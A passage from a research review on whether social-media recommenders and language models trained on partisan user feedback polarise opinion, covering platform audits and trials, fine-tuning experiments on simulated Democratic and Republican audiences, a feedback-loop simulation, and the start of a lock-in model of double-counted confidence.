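All of these remedies depend on the model having the right mechanism. Two stable camps can result from bounded confidence, from social approval, or from recommenders that serve users who never meet. These causes call for different remedies but may produce final distributions of opinion that look the same. The evidence for the mechanisms is also uneven. The Friedkin-Johnsen model has support from experiments with human subjects, as Tsirtsis and colleagues note, while the reinforcement rates in Jiang and colleagues' simulations are random draws.

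The models can show that a set of assumptions is sufficient for an outcome, but not how often the outcome occurs. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, reviewed 144 studies and warned that simulations rest on heavy assumptions and are poor at revealing unexpected effects. For example, a model in which agents get all their news from one feed cannot show what happens when they hear opposing views at work. Cinus and colleagues state that they have no direct comparison with real data. Such a comparison would require observing the same users at the same time with and without a recommender, which is impossible in most real cases.

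## Experiments with recommender systems on real users

Randomised trials compare groups of users that differ only by chance, so they come close to observing the same users with and without a recommender. Researchers have run such trials on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter), and on a copy of YouTube. They have also run audits, which record what recommenders recommend but don't measure anyone's opinions. The trials give strong evidence that recommenders change what people see and watch. The effects on opinions are much smaller, and the clearest is a shift in one direction rather than a split into camps.

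### What the systems recommend

Auditors of YouTube often use bots, automated accounts that watch videos and record the recommendations. In a 2024 study, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had "counterfactual bots" replay the viewing histories of real Americans. Bots with identical histories can then make different choices, which helps separate the recommender's contribution from the user's. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the data, reports that YouTube steered users with extreme tastes towards more moderate content. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which reviews the audits, adds that an extremist history quickly stopped affecting recommendations once a bot switched to moderate videos.

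This counts against the popular idea of a rabbit hole, in which recommendations become increasingly extreme. An earlier audit with 100,000 bots concluded that YouTube directed right-wing users to extreme content, but even in that audit, the content became only slightly more extreme along a chain of recommendations.

Audits disagree about whether YouTube leans left or right. Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023) concluded from 360 bots that *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, but an audit using real people's accounts found a centre-right lean for all users. On TikTok, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports a Republican skew and compares it with what views, likes and follower counts alone would produce. A lean that applies to all users would push them in the same direction rather than divide them.

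*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compares X's algorithmic "For You" feed with the same accounts' chronological "Following" feed. The algorithm increased right-leaning content by more than 22% for left-leaning users and reduced left-leaning content by 17% for right-leaning users. This made left-leaning users' feeds more varied and right-leaning users' feeds narrower, whereas the filter-bubble theory predicts that both would narrow. Bots have no opinions to change, so audits that use them can't show how these feeds affect people.

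### Trials that found little change in attitudes

The largest early trials came from a collaboration between academics and Meta during the 2020 US election. One replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), who revisit this trial in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, note that the change substantially altered the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. In another trial, with 23,377 Facebook users, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut content from like-minded sources by about a third. They report in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* that this had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes.

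These trials weakened an existing recommender, whereas Liu and colleagues made a recommender more partisan. They built a site that looked like YouTube and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments, one on gun control and three on the minimum wage. In the first three, participants watched an opening video and then picked each next one from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. Some participants saw three recommendations that took the same side as the previous video and one that took the other, while the rest saw two from each side. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and participants answered questions about the policy a week before and immediately after the session.

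The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The liberal share of chosen videos rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 points among conservatives. Policy attitudes, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), hardly changed. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, and nearly all the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions came from one minimum-wage experiment, where the slanted system moved conservatives to the right by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video to the right by 0.05.

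Liu and colleagues randomly chose the opening video for moderates, and its slant had effects two or three times as large as the smallest algorithm effect they could reliably detect. The null results therefore can't be explained by an outcome that was impossible to change. The effect of the opening video was clear when the later recommendations were also slanted, but not when they were balanced. This hints that a recommender can preserve the effect of an initial video even if it adds little of its own.

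However, participants chose at most four videos, so a difference of 6 to 12 points amounts to only a quarter to a half of one video per person. The fourth experiment partly addresses this limitation by removing choice. Its 1,032 participants watched fixed sequences of videos on the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. Increasing extremity had no detectable effect on attitudes. Together, the four experiments rule out large immediate effects of slanted or escalating videos on these two issues. They don't test a feedback loop that adapts to the user over months, because none of them personalised recommendations to a participant's viewing history.

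In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing the feedback loop between recommendations and viewing on YouTube itself. They gave 2,142 frequent users a browser extension for a month. The first week was only observation. For the next two weeks, the extension played videos from reliable, balanced news channels in the background for one group, so that YouTube would count them as part of those users' history. YouTube then recommended more news to this group, and they watched more of it. Their viewing also became less one-sided, especially among conservatives, and this outlasted the treatment. Recommendations influenced viewing more than viewing influenced later recommendations, which is direct evidence of the loop that the mathematical models assume. Affective polarisation and the other attitudes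 measured didn't change.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The trials described so far studied people who had probably used recommenders for years. If the first months of exposure have a lasting effect, removing the algorithm later might change nothing, even if it had already influenced people. Gauthier and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2023 by randomly assigning 4,965 active US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

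The table shows each change in percentage points, compared with users who stayed on their original feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | -1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Zelensky | +7.4 | -0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

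All the effects of switching on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off are. Sample size doesn't explain this, because the comparison for switching off had more people (3,759) than the one for switching on (1,206). For policy priorities, the reported p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly -1 to +3 points for switching off, which excludes a reversal of the full 4.7 points. On an index of all the policy and news questions, switching on moved opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction.

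Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Posts from conservative accounts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, compared with 3% for liberal posts. The algorithmic feed also showed more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations. Users switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists, and someone who later returns to a chronological feed still sees posts from those accounts. In a smaller group that let the researchers record their feeds, people exposed to the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts even in their chronological feeds.

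Meta's chronological-feed trial therefore leaves open whether the algorithm had already affected users, because its null result shows only that a few months without the algorithm did not undo any such effects. The same explanation may apply to Facebook, although no comparable trial has switched its algorithm on.

The experiment didn't test this explanation directly, because nobody had the algorithmic feed switched on and then off again. The researchers inferred that the effect persists by comparing two groups, and people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the others in ways the researchers didn't measure. The results held after the groups were reweighted to match in age, education and other recorded traits, but reweighting can't adjust for an unrecorded trait such as a desire for control. The experiment also didn't randomise whom people followed, so it can't prove that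 the new accounts caused the change in opinion.

The shift was in one direction. The feed did not move liberals to the left and conservatives to the right, as a filter bubble would. Switching the algorithm on hardly changed partisanship or affective polarisation, with an estimated effect of -0.004 standard deviations. However, the shift seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats barely moved. If so, the two sides did end up somewhat further apart on policy, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

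### Reranking as a remedy

Affective polarisation does change when researchers rerank feeds to show more or less hostility. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days of normal use, the extension moved flagged posts down the feed for some users and added flagged posts from their own side for others, in both cases for a week. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

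Participants rated the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those shown fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group's, and those shown more gave ratings 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. The 95% intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 and from -4.79 to -0.17, so either effect could be tiny, though it is reassuring that they point in opposite directions. Anger and sadness changed while people were scrolling, but not in the survey after the experiment. The researchers did not measure whether the change in feelings towards the other party lasted.

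Nyhan and colleagues had demoted posts based on who shared them, regardless of tone. The contrast suggests that hostile content matters more than like-minded content, although the platforms and elections also differed. The results of *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) are consistent with this. The study asked Twitter users how they felt after reading individual tweets. Tweets chosen by the engagement-based algorithm made people feel worse about the other side and better about their own than tweets from the chronological feed did.

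A much longer trial found a similarly small improvement. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings for six months around the 2024 election. Two rankings promoted constructive posts, and one of those also demoted toxic ones. The other three added news from varied sources, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or posts that contradicted political stereotypes.

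Averaged over all five rankings, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees, and the broader index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The two most effective rankings, one that added news and one that promoted constructive posts while demoting toxic ones, each reduced the index by a little over 0.04 standard deviations. Promoting constructive posts alone had no statistically significant effect. Part of the improvement came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which is less clearly a good thing. Support for partisan violence and empathy for the other side didn't change measurably.

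Stray and colleagues found a small commercial cost. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the effect might be larger if a platform also changed its mobile app.

Both trials used language models or similar classifiers to pick out posts. A platform could also have a language model do the ranking, and the result depends heavily on the model's instructions. Ghasemian and colleagues gave three models the recent viewing histories of 97 Americans, divided into 9,848 short sessions, and had them reorder the videos that YouTube had recommended. They measured how often a video that shared the history's political leaning ranked above one that didn't. In right-leaning sessions, the focus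 of their analysis, this happened 50% of the time in YouTube's own order, the same as chance, and between 59% and 71% of the time when the models were told only to personalise.

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8 also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos towards the top for these users, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not. When instructed to broaden the selection and demote such videos, all three models ranked them lower than YouTube did, and their lists still matched users' interests at least as well as YouTube's. The political variety of the top ten was only about the same as YouTube's, so the instructions mostly undid the narrowing that personalisation had caused.

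A simple method that ranked videos by their textual similarity to the viewing history narrowed the selection about as much as the language models did. The narrowing therefore comes from the goal of matching past viewing, not from anything peculiar to language models. The reassuring results of the 2024 bot study thus describe YouTube's system as it was then, and provide little evidence about what another recommender would do with the same videos. However, nobody watched the reordered lists, so their effect on opinions is unknown. The automated labels for conspiratorial or extreme content are also imperfect. When Ghasemian and colleagues checked them, human judges agreed with only 62% of the positive ones.

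### Slow and accumulated effects

Liu and colleagues conclude that their results are hard to reconcile with claims that YouTube radicalises large numbers of people. The usual reply is that participants had already used such platforms for years, and that a few minutes or weeks is too short to detect a slow process. The evidence affects these two arguments differently.

If past exposure to the algorithm had already had its full effect on polarisation, switching the algorithm on should polarise people with less exposure. Gauthier and colleagues switched it on for such people, and affective polarisation didn't change. Their result supports the idea that recommenders can shift opinions in ways that a switch-off trial would miss, but not the idea that they divide people. The test is imperfect because users of the chronological feed had still spent time on a platform where most other people used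 the algorithm.

The argument that recommenders act too slowly for short experiments to detect is harder to dismiss. According to Stray and colleagues, the gap between Americans' feelings towards the two parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the last four decades. If a recommender widened the gap among its users at that rate, the effect after seven weeks would be about 0.08 degrees. The experiment in which Piccardi and colleagues reduced hostile posts had 727 participants and a margin of error of about 2 degrees. With the same precision per participant, a trial would need almost 900,000 people to detect 0.08 degrees reliably. A null result from a short experiment therefore does not rule out a slow effect that would matter a great deal over a decade, but it is not evidence for one either. The gap also began growing long before social media feeds existed.

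Experiments with short exposure can still be informative. Liu and colleagues reviewed a decade of persuasion experiments in the journal *PNAS* and found a median exposure of 101 seconds, and many of those experiments changed people's attitudes. The longer reranking trial also didn't produce a much larger effect than the one-week trial, which suggests that effects don't simply add up over time. Stray and colleagues think they measured a stable final effect, because users generally adjust to a new ranking within about three months. But the two trials changed feeds in different ways, and the last survey took place in January 2025, before the six months were over.

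None of these trials can measure what happens when a platform changes the feed for everyone. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking algorithms also affect what people have an incentive to post, and a trial on a few thousand users doesn't change those incentives. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation more than a trial does, because creators would adapt to the new ranking. That is plausible but untested, and in at least one mathematical model of creators, more diverse recommendations increased polarisation.

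A stronger test would assign new users, or whole communities, to different feeds for several years. Liu and colleagues had trouble recruiting enough people for sessions of about 23 minutes, so a platform would almost certainly have to run the longer test.

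## Language models trained on feedback from separate political audiences

Learning from users changes the answers a language model gives, whereas in a recommender it changes which articles or videos people see. If Democrats and Republicans use different chatbots, and each company trains its chatbot on its own users' preferences, the chatbots could drift apart politically. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, call this the centrifugal alignment spiral. People choose models partly by politics, models move towards the opinions of their own users, and the resulting differences influence which models people choose next. There is good evidence that people choose by politics and laboratory evidence that models can learn from a partisan audience, but very little evidence that people would respond to the resulting differences.

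### Who chooses which chatbot

Törnberg and colleagues take their evidence on how people choose AI systems from a companion experiment led by Michael Heseltine, in which 1,884 Americans judged answers from four systems and then chose one to use. Some participants saw the brand names and others saw neutral labels. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the initial task and 19.9 points in a later task that paid participants for accuracy.

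Participants also tended to return to a model they had previously preferred. Overall, 71% did so, compared with the 25% expected if they had picked at random among four models. The estimated repeat rates were about 77% in the group with brand names and 65% in the group without them, so brand loyalty explains only part of this tendency.

These partisan gaps are small enough that each model would still get feedback from many people in both parties. If equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans chose between two models, a gap of 10.3 points would give each model an audience split about 55 to 45, and a gap of 19.9 points would make the split about 60 to 40.

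Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, analysed about 1.67 million requests in which users of X asked Grok or Perplexity, another AI system with an account there, to check a claim. Requests to Grok came much more often from Republicans than from Democrats, while requests to Perplexity came more often from Democrats. Accuracy doesn't obviously explain this difference, since in a sample of 100 posts Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%.

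People sort themselves more sharply when the political difference is obvious. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested two fact-checking chatbots built on the same language model. One could search only left-leaning news sites and the other only right-leaning ones, and each had instructions to reflect the matching ideology. In one experiment, 293 Americans chose a bot after seeing examples of its sources, such as The Guardian and MSNBC or Fox News and Breitbart. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning bot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

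If users were half liberal and half conservative, with no moderates, those choices would make the left-leaning bot's audience 71% liberal and the right-leaning bot's audience 85% conservative. But participants chose before either bot had answered anything, so they were probably judging the news outlets. Their choices are weak evidence of how people would react to subtler differences between two chatbots' answers.

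Most chatbot users also do not use the politically distinctive systems. According to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44% of US adults had used ChatGPT, compared with 8% for Grok and 6% for Claude. In *From I’ve Heard of That to I Use It*, a consumer survey by the market-research firm EMI Research Solutions, 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT. ChatGPT would therefore learn from both parties even if Grok and Claude did not.

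### Training on one party's preferences

Törnberg and colleagues trained identical copies of a model on feedback from different simulated audiences to test whether an audience can change a model. They used OpinionQA, a dataset of multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys that records how Democrats and Republicans answered. For each of 500 questions on which the parties differed widely, the model generated eight candidate answers, and 50 simulated users compared them.

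One copy of the model had simulated users who were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and for the other copy the proportions were reversed. Each user preferred a candidate response whose answer had the most support in their party and rejected one whose answer had the least. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy on its own users' pairs of preferred and rejected responses, using direct preference optimisation.

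This feedback is far more partisan than real answers would be. For example, if 60% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans favour option A over option B, every simulated Democrat prefers A and every simulated Republican prefers B. A then wins 90% of comparisons in the mostly Democratic audience and 10% in the mostly Republican one. If simulated users had disagreed within each party as much as the survey respondents did, A would have won 57.5% and 37.5%, a gap of 20 points instead of 80.

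Törnberg and colleagues then compared the two copies on 160 questions that were not used in training but also had large partisan differences. The prompts did not mention the user's politics. The table shows how often the copies chose different answers. Results for the stronger training are averages over five runs.

| Model | Stronger training | Weaker training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | 3.1% |
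| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 3.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | not tested |

The stronger training went through the data twice instead of once and used three times the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the model's weights. After the weaker training, the copies disagreed on only about five or six of the 160 questions. So whether a partisan audience affects a model's answers depends heavily on how strongly a company trains on that audience's feedback, and companies disclose little about this.

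The copies could disagree without having moved towards their audiences, so Törnberg and colleagues scored each chosen answer by its support among Democrats minus its support among Republicans. In the example above, A scores 0.60 - 0.35 = 0.25 and B scores -0.25. If the copy with the Democratic audience chooses A and the other chooses B, the "directional political gap" on that question is 0.25 - (-0.25) = 0.5.

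The average gap was in the expected direction in all five runs for each of the three models. If the direction were random, the chance of this for any one model would be 1 in 32. This is the study's best evidence that the audience made a difference, because the researchers did not train pairs of copies on identical audiences as a control. Randomness in training may therefore account for some of the disagreements, but it wouldn't consistently make the same copy more Democratic.

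The gap was also small, and the figures that the researchers use to calibrate their later simulation imply an average of about 0.02 to 0.05 under the stronger training. If all of Qwen's disagreements had resembled the one in the example, its gap would have been about 0.2. Real questions often have more than two options or smaller partisan differences, but many disagreements still seem not to have been clearly partisan, or to have run in the opposite direction. When the researchers changed the wording and format of the prompts, the copies still disagreed, but GPT-OSS's directional gap weakened.

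### Topics left out of the training

A copy might do well on new questions only because they resemble its training questions. In a stricter test, Törnberg and colleagues removed every training question on one area, such as foreign policy or economic policy and welfare, and tested the copies on that area alone. They did this for four areas, with five runs each.

Qwen's copies still chose different answers on 39.8% of questions, or 33.7% with a second prompt format. They kept about two thirds of the original directional gap with one format and more than four fifths with the other. Mistral's copies showed a stable partisan difference mainly on economic policy and welfare. GPT-OSS's copies also disagreed, but the direction of their disagreement varied with the topic and the prompt.

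The Qwen result is the most worrying because it suggests that a company could not keep a model neutral on immigration just by discarding feedback about immigration. But Qwen is the smallest of the three models, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the two larger ones did not reproduce the result consistently. The foreign policy test had only eight questions, so changing one answer moves that result by 12.5 percentage points.

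All of these tests use fixed-option survey questions from the same dataset that supplied the feedback. A model that chooses more Republican options on these questions may not give a more Republican answer when someone asks for help understanding a tax bill.

### More feedback and pooled feedback

Törnberg and colleagues used an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to study the amount and the source of feedback. When they raised the number of simulated users per question from 10 to 20 to 50, disagreement between the copies rose from 20.6% to 26.9% to 32.9%. The users did not become more extreme, and the training included no new questions. But adding users also added training pairs, many of them repeats, so the increase in disagreement may be another effect of training harder.

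They then pooled the feedback in steps, by replacing more and more of each copy's users with users drawn from the whole survey population. If that population is split about evenly between the parties, each level of pooling corresponds roughly to a less partisan audience:

| Users from the shared population | Approximate party split | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 to 10 | 31.9% |
| 25% | 80 to 20 | 21.3% |
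| 50% | 70 to 30 | 16.9% |
| 75% | 60 to 40 | 10.0% |
| 100% | 50 to 50 | 3.8% |

Pooling almost eliminated the disagreement, cutting it from 31.9% to 3.8%. The researchers ran each condition only once, but one condition, training with 20 users per question and no pooling, appears in both experiments and gives a rough idea of how much single runs vary. Disagreement was 26.9% in one experiment and 31.9% in the other. Variation of that size can't explain the overall fall, but the exact steps in between are unreliable.

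The row with a 60 to 40 split roughly matches the split implied by the larger partisan gap in the choice experiment. The copies still disagreed on 10% of questions, but the directional gap had almost vanished. It was 0.057 without pooling, slightly under 0.009 at 75% pooling, and 0.009 with full pooling. With full pooling both copies learn from the same population, so the remaining gap can only be chance. In this one run, an audience about as partisan as the experiment suggests therefore had no detectable partisan effect. Repeated updates might still add up to a partisan effect, which a single round of training can't show.

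### When small differences would grow

Törnberg and colleagues explore repeated updates with an agent-based model of 5,000 users and four AI models. Each user has a fixed political position $x$ between -1 (left) and +1 (right), drawn from two equally large groups centred on -0.4 and +0.4. The AI models start close to 0, with small random differences. In every round, each user chooses a model, and is more likely to choose one whose position $z$ is close to $x$. Sensitivity to that distance is $\alpha$. Each model then updates its position:

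$$z(t+1) = z(t) + \eta\,[\bar f(t) - z(t)] - \lambda\, z(t)$$

Here $\bar f$ is the average feedback from the model's own users, $\eta$ is how strongly the model responds to it, and $\lambda$ is regularisation, which pulls the model back towards a shared neutral position. The simulation can produce clusters of models and audiences, but its users never change their opinions, so it can't show people becoming more polarised.

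The choice experiment gives a rough idea of $\alpha$. Suppose there are two models, and one is closer to a user's position by $2d$. The user chooses it with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\alpha d}}$$

A user on the other side chooses that same model with probability $1-P$. The partisan gap is the difference between these probabilities:

$$g = 2P - 1 = \frac{1-e^{-2\alpha d}}{1+e^{-2\alpha d}} = \tanh(\alpha d)$$

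So $\alpha = \operatorname{artanh}(g)/d$, which is about 1.03 when $g = 0.103$ and $d = 0.10$. Nobody measured $d$, the political difference that participants perceived, so the researchers tried both 0.10 and 0.05. A smaller $d$ implies that users are more sensitive, because a smaller perceived difference produced the same gap.

The update rule also determines how sensitive users must be for a spiral to start. Take two models at $+z$ and $-z$, with half of the users at +0.4 and half at -0.4. The right-leaning model's audience has an average position of $0.4\tanh(\alpha z)$, which is about $0.4\,\alpha z$ when $z$ is small. The model moves outwards only if its audience is further out than it is, by enough to overcome regularisation:

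$$\eta\,(0.4\,\alpha z - z) > \lambda z \quad\text{or}\quad \alpha > \frac{1+\lambda/\eta}{0.4}$$

At the researchers' main settings, $\eta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the limit is 3. The spread of opinions within their two groups lowers it slightly, to about 2.9. Only one of the four estimates from the choice experiment is above that:

| Partisan gap | Assumed $d$ | Implied $\alpha$ | Small differences |
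|---|---|---|---|
| 10.3 points | 0.10 | 1.03 | shrink |
| 10.3 points | 0.05 | 2.07 | shrink |
| 19.9 points | 0.10 | 2.02 | shrink |
| 19.9 points | 0.05 | 4.03 | grow |

The main simulation uses $\alpha = 4$, close to the highest estimate. The models move apart and attract increasingly different audiences. Their initial and final positions correlate at 0.974, so a model that starts slightly to the left for no particular reason usually ends up on the left.

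Habit makes a spiral more likely. If users also have the 71% tendency to return to the same model, an early lead carries over from one round to the next, and the limit on $\alpha$ falls to about 1.8. The two middle estimates are then just high enough for differences to grow. But people may return to a model partly because it suits their politics, so adding habit may count the same preference twice. Törnberg and colleagues likewise conclude that the human data allow plausible scenarios on both sides of the boundary.

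They also ran a version in which users still chose their models, but the software randomly reassigned their feedback among the models. This largely eliminated the divergence, as did giving all models the same pooled feedback. The simulated models therefore diverge because they learn from their own audiences. The update rule makes this result almost inevitable, though, so it is not evidence about real companies. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.05 also reduced the divergence, as expected, because the formula's limit on $\alpha$ rises to about 5.

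The rounds do not correspond to any particular length of time, so the simulation does not show whether the spiral, if it is real, would take months or decades.

### Do people respond to the answers or to the brand?

The spiral requires users to respond to the models' political positions. If users choose a model by brand instead, partisan audiences could still make the models diverge, but only to a limited extent. With two fixed audiences split 60 to 40, their average positions would be ±0.08, and the models would settle at about ±0.07 under the same update rule.

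Brand seems to matter a great deal. *@Grok Is This True?* covers requests from February to September 2025, when Republicans were already much more likely to use Grok for fact-checks. Yet *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay on a survey about AI models' political answers, reports that Americans judged Grok's answers the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. It also suggests that people in both parties did not want chatbots that kept them in an echo chamber. In the survey experiment by Renault and colleagues, Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew the answers came from Grok, but they showed no such split for Perplexity.

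Another example is OpenAI's reputation score, which Axios (2026) reports was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher two years later. This would be odd if people judged the company by its models' politics, because in a test reported in Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), an OpenAI model forced to name a candidate in midterm races picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers. OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and did not reflect ChatGPT, so ordinary users may never see such answers.

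*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans. Some were warned that a chatbot was biased against their party before it discussed an economic misconception with them, and the warning made it less persuasive. The impression of bias came from the warning, not from anything the model had learned from its users.

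He and colleagues found that a chatbot with opposing politics can still persuade people. In the experiment in which everyone used both chatbots, correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale and lowered trust in false ones by 0.78. The perceived political distance between user and chatbot made little difference, except for true headlines that were far from the user's politics. If people still find a chatbot with opposing politics useful and persuasive, they have less reason to stop using it.

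There is still no direct test. Törnberg and colleagues suggest letting people choose between the copies they trained on Democratic and Republican feedback, without telling them which is which. If people could not tell the copies apart, or didn't care, the third step of the spiral would not occur.

Observing the chatbot market can't replace that experiment, because a conservative chatbot with conservative users may have learned from them, or they may have chosen it because its owner had already made it conservative. Separating social influence from homophily among friends poses the same difficulty. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed much in response to shifting politics in Washington, although newer chatbots on conservative social media sites were dividing the market. Grok's owner deliberately configured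 it to be less "woke", as He and colleagues note.

### One model that answers each party differently

A company could also keep both Democrats and Republicans as customers by giving each group different answers. Törnberg and colleagues tested this by training a single copy of each model on equal amounts of Democratic and Republican feedback, with the user's party stated in every example. They then asked each model the same new questions, once as a Democrat and once as a Republican.

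Mistral gave the two parties different answers on about 19 to 24% of the questions, and its answers moved towards the stated party. Qwen's answers differed on only 3 to 4%, and the differences had almost no partisan direction. GPT-OSS's results depended on the prompt format. Mistral had shown the least divergence between separately trained copies and Qwen the most. Adapting easily to individual users may reduce how much a model shifts as a whole, but with three models and one run each, the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

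Such a model would remove a reason for users to switch to a competitor. It could also create a filter bubble within one product, which outsiders would find harder to notice than two chatbots with openly different politics. There is some evidence of this in a deployed system. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) reports that turning on ChatGPT's memory moved its answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party.

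### Who would set the shared target

Pooling feedback looks like the most effective remedy in both the training experiment and the simulation, but it is harder to do in practice. The experiment pooled feedback from a survey of the whole population, while a company can easily pool feedback only from its own users. If 90% of them are Republicans, the pooled feedback will still be 90% Republican. To balance the feedback, the company would need to give the few Democrats much more weight, collect opinions from people who don't use its product, or share feedback with competitors.

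Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference datasets, common evaluation standards and independent audits as ways to coordinate. They expect resistance from companies that want to protect their data and cater to their existing users. Policymakers could set standards that don't require companies to exchange raw user data.

Pooling feedback also requires someone to choose whose feedback to include. A worldwide chatbot trained on pooled American feedback would apply American political preferences in every other country, while one trained on feedback from all its users would favour those who give it most often. A simple average can also override a minority on questions that matter mainly to that minority. Törnberg and colleagues recognise that pooling does not remove these political choices, and call for public participation and independent oversight in making them. Because pooling prevents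 divergence by making models more alike, any bias in the shared target would affect all users.

The Manhattan Institute's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* instead proposes that AI systems be accurate about facts and neutral on lawful moral and political views. This avoids making the majority's opinion the target, but somebody must still decide which answers are neutral. The political economist Andrew Hall hopes companies will survey the public to evaluate their models and adjust them as norms change. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that surveys on the scale required are still too expensive.

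Though he worries about echo chambers, Hall also sees an advantage in offering separate models for different political views, because no company would then seem to dictate values to everyone. *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* proposes a menu of ideological lenses that users select openly, so that the system doesn't have to guess their politics. A menu would not necessarily start a spiral, because a company could offer a conservative and a progressive lens without training either on the preferences of the people who select it.

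## Language models trained on feedback from everyone

Pooling everyone's feedback could keep chatbots from drifting apart politically, but it would also expose all users to the same errors. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that a language model learns what its users believe, repeats it to them with apparent authority, and then learns it again from people it has already influenced. The whole population would become one echo chamber instead of separate camps, converge on false beliefs and have trouble correcting them. Laboratory experiments support parts of this feedback loop, but there is little evidence that the full loop operates among real chatbot users.

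### How double counting produces false certainty

In the model by Qiu and colleagues, one AI and $N-1$ people estimate an unknown number. Each makes a new measurement every round, with independent random errors of variance $\sigma^2$. Confidence means precision, the inverse of variance, so after $t$ rounds each participant's private evidence justifies a confidence of $p(t) = t/\sigma^2$.

People also hear the AI's estimate, and the AI hears everyone's. If $h$ is a person's total confidence and $a$ is the AI's, then

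$$h(t+1) = p(t+1) + \lambda_2\, a(t)$$

$$a(t+1) = p(t+1) + (N-1)\,\lambda_1\, h(t)$$

$\lambda_2$ is how much people trust the AI, and $\lambda_1$ is how much weight the AI gives each person's report. A value of 1 means counting a reported confidence in full, and 0.1 means counting a tenth of it. Each participant's aggregate belief is the average of their private estimate and the estimates they hear, weighted by these confidences.

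Adding confidences is correct only if the sources are independent. Suppose a person's measurements suggest 12. The AI updates on these and reports an estimate slightly closer to 12, which the person takes as separate confirmation. The AI then treats the person's increased confidence as new evidence, and neither corrects for the double counting. Qiu and colleagues think this is realistic because developers treat users' preferences as independent of the model, and users see chatbots as objective third parties.

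Putting the second equation into the first shows what happens over two rounds:

$$h(t+2) = p(t+2) + \lambda_2\, p(t+1) + (N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2\, h(t)$$

A person's old confidence therefore comes back multiplied by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this product is above 1, confidence grows even without new evidence.

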